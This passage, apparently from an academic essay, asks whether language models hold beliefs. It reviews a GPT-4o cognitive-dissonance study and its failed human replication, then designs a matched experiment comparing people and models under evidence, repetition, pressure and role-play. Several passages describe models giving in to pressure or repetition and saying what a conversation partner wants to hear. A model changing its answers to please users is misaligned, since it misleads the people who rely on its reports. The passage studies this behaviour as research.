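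The human experiment has not replicated well, however. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Most of the students wrote arguments for raising their own university's fees, and nearly all the laboratories had asked for their opinion at least a week earlier. On a nine-point scale, support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 point among students who were reminded that they were free to refuse, by 0.97 among those who were simply told to write the arguments, and by 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. Writing the arguments therefore had a small effect, but choice had no detectable effect.

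Critics, including Eddie Harmon-Jones, who also co-wrote the GPT-4o study, replied that the students who received an instruction may still have felt fairly free. These students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for the others. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answer that nine earlier experiments had reported an even stronger sense of freedom in such groups, and that psychologists had still counted them as support for the theory. They also found that the earlier experiments typically had only 13 or 14 people in each group. They claim to have raised serious doubts about this way of testing Festinger's theory, but not to have refuted it.

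In the replication, students in 39 laboratories shifted their attitudes just as much without a choice as with one. GPT-4o shifted further when it had a choice, which Lehr and colleagues considered humanlike. They considered its large shift without a choice untypical of people. If the replication's result is right, GPT-4o was more sensitive to choice than people are, and it behaved more like people as psychology textbooks describe them than like the students.

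A model that reproduces a classic psychological effect may have learned to do so from textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a 2026 study of such effects in models, treats this contamination as a problem researchers need to allow for. The concern is justified for the essay experiment, which is among the most famous in psychology.

Another, simpler explanation is that the model predicts what the writer of the essay would say next. We infer more about someone's opinion of Putin if they freely chose to praise him than if their employer ordered them to, and a model making this prediction should infer the same. It would then rate Putin higher after a free choice without any discomfort or need to be consistent. So an effect of context could depend on choice, contrary to what Lehr and colleagues suggest.

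Other psychologists have also criticized the study. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary by Cummins and colleagues, reports that an essay's slant affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it, which suggests the model was responding to the text rather than to having written it. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), say that they claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and that new data undermine the commentary's evidence. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a "self-attribution effect" in models' moral reasoning, so authorship may matter in some settings. To settle whether authorship matters for the essays, researchers could vary authorship and choice separately, for example by showing the model an essay that another writer had freely chosen to write.

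Lehr and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o's shifts were far larger than those in human studies, but this comparison is misleading. They measured the shifts with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Suppose an essay moves both people and a model by one point. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect size *d* is 0.5. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, *d* is 4. We would expect the model's ratings to vary less because talking to one model 900 times is more like interviewing one person 900 times than interviewing 900 people. Every conversation uses the same weights, whereas students arrive with different opinions.

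### What counts as the same treatment?

GPT-4o also had the full text of the essay in its context when it rated Putin, whereas the students had to rely on memory. Differences like this matter even more when we compare retraining a model with arguing with a person. The table pairs each way of changing a model with its nearest human counterpart.

| What people do to a model | Nearest human counterpart | An important difference |
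|---|---|---|
| Pretrain it | Upbringing and schooling | A child can try things out and ask questions |
| Fine-tune it on documents | Months in a closed community, such as a cult or an army | A recruit can object, and may be able to leave |
| Edit its weights directly | An operation on the brain | No surgeon can replace one chosen belief |
| Give it a character in a system prompt | Asking someone to play a part | An actor has a life outside the part |
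| Give it an argument or evidence | Giving a person the same argument or evidence | The model can still read every word when it answers |

The argument from adjustability is most persuasive when it compares different kinds of intervention. People often hold out through an hour of argument, while a developer can retrain a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F. But retraining is a much greater intervention than argument. If a surgeon could rewrite a person's memories of baking, that person would presumably say 450°F too, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never believed anything about cakes.

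Fine-tuning on documents falls somewhere between immersion and surgery. The content matters, as it does in immersion, since Llama could use a claim better after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description. But the model could not reject the documents, as in surgery, and it learned from them even when they carried a warning. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the essay replication, draws on research into military conscription and fraternity hazing. Such studies are probably a better match for fine-tuning than a five-minute writing task, though researchers can't randomly assign people to years of immersion.

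It isn't obvious how much immersion would be equivalent for a person. If each of the 40,000 documents about cakes had 500 words, they would total 20 million words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 167 days to finish them, and it wouldn't be surprising if that much reading changed their mind.

But a model may have read two trillion words in pretraining, and 20 million is a hundred-thousandth of that. Someone who has heard or read 20,000 words a day for twenty years has taken in 146 million, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 1,460 words, about the length of a magazine article. So the same training equals almost half a year of reading if we match the number of words, but one article if we match the share of all the words taken in so far. A sceptic will prefer the second comparison and a defender the first. Neither is clearly right, because people learn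 far more from each word than models do.

Arguments are much easier to match, since a person and a model can read the same messages. The fairest experiments will therefore start with arguments, even though they can't show whether a model has a belief after retraining.

### What remains after the conversation?

A person takes a change of mind home, whereas a model without memory starts every conversation from the same weights. To see how much this matters, we can take two measurements:

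immediate change = rating right after the argument − first rating

share kept = (later rating − first rating) ÷ immediate change

Suppose Lena is 80% sure of something, drops to 60% after an argument, and is at 68% a month later. Of her 20-point drop, 12 points (60%) remain. A model starts at 80%, drops to 40%, and is back at 80% in a new conversation, so none of its 40-point drop remains. The model is less stable than Lena during the argument but more stable afterwards.

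Many people keep at least part of such a change, as the experiments on conspiracy theories and British politics showed. If we judged firmness only by a delayed test, a model that any user could talk into anything would wrongly look firmer than most people, because the test would take place in a new conversation that doesn't contain the argument.

For the same reason, we shouldn't count the reset as a failure to change its mind either. A fairer test would give the model a way to keep what it learned. Researchers could continue the same conversation after a long stretch of unrelated work, or start a new one in which the model can read its notes from the first. Geng and colleagues point to the persistent memory of recent assistants, and worry that a user might see an assistant's moral views drift from session to session. So whether a model returns to its first answer depends partly on how a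 company has set it up.

Even a reset doesn't guarantee the same answer. In pilot studies, Lehr and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin varied between days and between accounts, so they always ran one conversation of each kind together. To measure how far a model returns to its first answer, researchers should ask for that answer many times.

A retrained model shows the opposite pattern, because it carries the change into every new conversation. Waiting a month wouldn't test whether the change lasts, since the model's weights don't change while it is idle. Further training on other subjects is a better equivalent of a delay. Models that learned twenty invented facts one after another lost many of the earlier ones as they learned the later ones, much as people forget what they crammed for an exam.

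### A matched experiment

Suppose researchers recruit 500 people and several models. All of them first read a notice from a ferry company, according to which the last boat to an island leaves at 6 p.m. The researchers have invented the island, so nobody knows anything about it beforehand, and a model can't recognize the question from its training. Each person or model then exchanges five messages with a partner, who follows one of five scripts:

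- **Evidence:** the partner passes on a newer notice from the company, with a summer timetable that gives 8 p.m.
- **Repetition:** the partner keeps saying that the last boat leaves at 8 p.m. and gives no reasons.
- **Pressure:** the partner says the same, acts hurt by any disagreement and threatens to leave.
- **Role:** the partner asks the participant to play a clerk who thinks the last boat leaves at 8 p.m.
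- **Control:** the partner talks about whether dogs make better pets than cats.

The control conversation shows how much ratings drift without any argument about ferries. Moore and colleagues used a similar control with people, some of whom rated one claim while discussing a trivial topic. Their results also show why the repetition script is needed. When they had language models play the person in the conversation, a program that only restated the claim moved the models more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, restating a claim about internet censorship raised a model's rating from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%. No people talked with the restating program, so we don't know how much it would have moved them.

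The researchers should then measure several things:

1. *A public answer.* The partner asks when the last boat leaves.
2. *A private answer.* People fill in a form that the partner won't see. For a model, the researchers copy the conversation and have someone else ask, explaining that the partner won't see the reply. This isn't as private as a form, because the partner's messages are still in the context, but it removes some of the reason to please the partner.
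3. *A related inference.* A nurse who lives on the island finishes work on the mainland at 7 p.m. Can she sleep at home tonight?
4. *Conduct.* The participant makes the nurse's travel arrangements and has to book either a boat ticket or a hotel room. People lose part of their payment if she gets stranded. For a model, the researchers make getting her a bed for the night part of the task.
5. *A delayed retest.* People answer again after a month. Models answer in a new conversation without memory, in one with notes, and in the old one after a lot of unrelated text.

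Moore and colleagues recorded people's beliefs after every message, which would be useful here too. In their conversations, about half the people hardly changed their beliefs, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back. A single rating at the end would not show this. But asking repeatedly may encourage people to stick to what they said earlier, so some participants should answer only at the end.

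A belief formed ten minutes earlier, like the one about the ferry, may be unusually easy to change. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with things that people and models have believed for longer, and adapt the scripts to each belief. Some of these beliefs should be connected to many others, such as that the heart pumps blood, and some should matter very little, such as which of two minor rivers is longer. Each participant should start out equally sure of the claims used, so that the researchers don't compare a strong belief with a guess. A participant who gives up the claim about the heart as easily as the one about the river is probably just agreeing with their partner.

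Finally, researchers should treat each model as one participant tested many times. They could then say, for instance, that a model yields to pressure more readily than 70% of people. Comparing the average person with a model's average over a thousand conversations would hide how much people differ.

### Which results would count for belief?

The size of the change matters less than what causes it. A simple score captures this:

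discrimination = change after evidence − change after repetition

Suppose people move by 40 points after the new timetable and by 5 after mere repetition. Their score is the difference, 35. A model that moves by 80 and 10 points scores 70, so it changes its answer more readily than people do in both cases but is also better at telling a reason from a repeated claim. A model that moves by 80 and 75 scores only 5, and its answer depends almost entirely on what its partner wants to hear. The score is only a rough guide, because someone can also overreact to good evidence.

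If the other measures changed together, that would be strong evidence of belief. A model that reads the summer timetable should give 8 p.m. in private as well as in public, conclude that the nurse can get home, and book the boat. After the role script, it should say 8 p.m. as the clerk but still book the hotel. We would expect a believer playing a part to say what the part requires but act on their own belief.

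If a model gives in publicly under the pressure script but still answers 6 p.m. in private and books the hotel, it has probably kept its belief, like those of Asch's participants who knew the group was wrong. If the private answer and the booking change too, pressure alone has changed whatever guides its behavior. That would be a reason to doubt that it held the kind of belief that responds to evidence, especially if it gives in just as easily about the heart.

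The clearest evidence against belief would be results that don't fit together at all. For example, a model might give 8 p.m. in private, infer that the nurse can't get home and then book the boat, with a different combination each time researchers repeat the conversation. No single view about the ferry would explain these responses, though the same model might still do well on questions about the heart.

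The results would come close to settling the question for someone who thinks of belief as a pattern of dispositions, but a representationalist such as Fodor would still ask what was inside the model.

Researchers need the human results to set the standard. If nearly everyone who says 8 p.m. under pressure still books the hotel, but a model books the boat, the difference is informative. If many people also book the boat, researchers should drop that measure as a test of belief. Otherwise, they would have to say that those people had no belief about when the ferry left.
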